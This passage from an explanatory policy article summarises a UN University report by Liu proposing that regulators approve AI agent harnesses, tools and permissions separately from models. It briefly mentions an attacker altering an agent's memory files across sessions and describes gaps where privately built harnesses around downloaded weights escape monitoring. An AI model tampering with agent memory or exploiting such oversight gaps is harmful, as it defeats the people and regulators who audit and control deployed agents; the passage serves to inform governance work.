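In the July 2026 United Nations University report, Liu proposed that regulators govern the harness itself. Liu is mainly concerned with public bodies and aid organisations, which need agents they can interrupt, audit and eventually replace. The report's 13 recommendations include separate approval for the model, the harness configuration and the finished application. Most current rules don't mention the harness, so approving a model may implicitly approve whatever harness someone later puts around it. Tests of the model alone also can't reveal that an attacker altered the agent's memory files in an earlier session.

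An organisation would document the agent's tools, permissions, memory settings and control loop. The amount of scrutiny would depend on factors such as how independently the agent acts, how sensitive its data is and whether people can undo its actions. An agent that only reads internal documents would need much less review than one that can change a database.

Reviewers could judge much of this by reading the configuration, whereas system governance depends on measuring how much more capable the product is than its model. The two approaches would differ on the security company that added memory and a shell. Under Liu's proposal, the shell would call for closer review straight away because it lets the agent change things. Retained reasoning might not, because it gives the agent no new permissions, even though a similar change greatly improved Sol's performance on the puzzle games. Liu also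 recommends testing the model and harness together, which could reveal a gain like that. But an aid organisation would test how well its agent sorts requests for help, and would have no reason to test whether it had become better at hacking.

Liu's approvals would cover organisations that openly buy or deploy agents. Someone who builds a private harness around downloaded weights wouldn't seek approval. If that person also owns the computers, cloud monitoring can't help either, and the remaining safeguards are the developer's decision about whether to release the weights and the defences of the eventual target.
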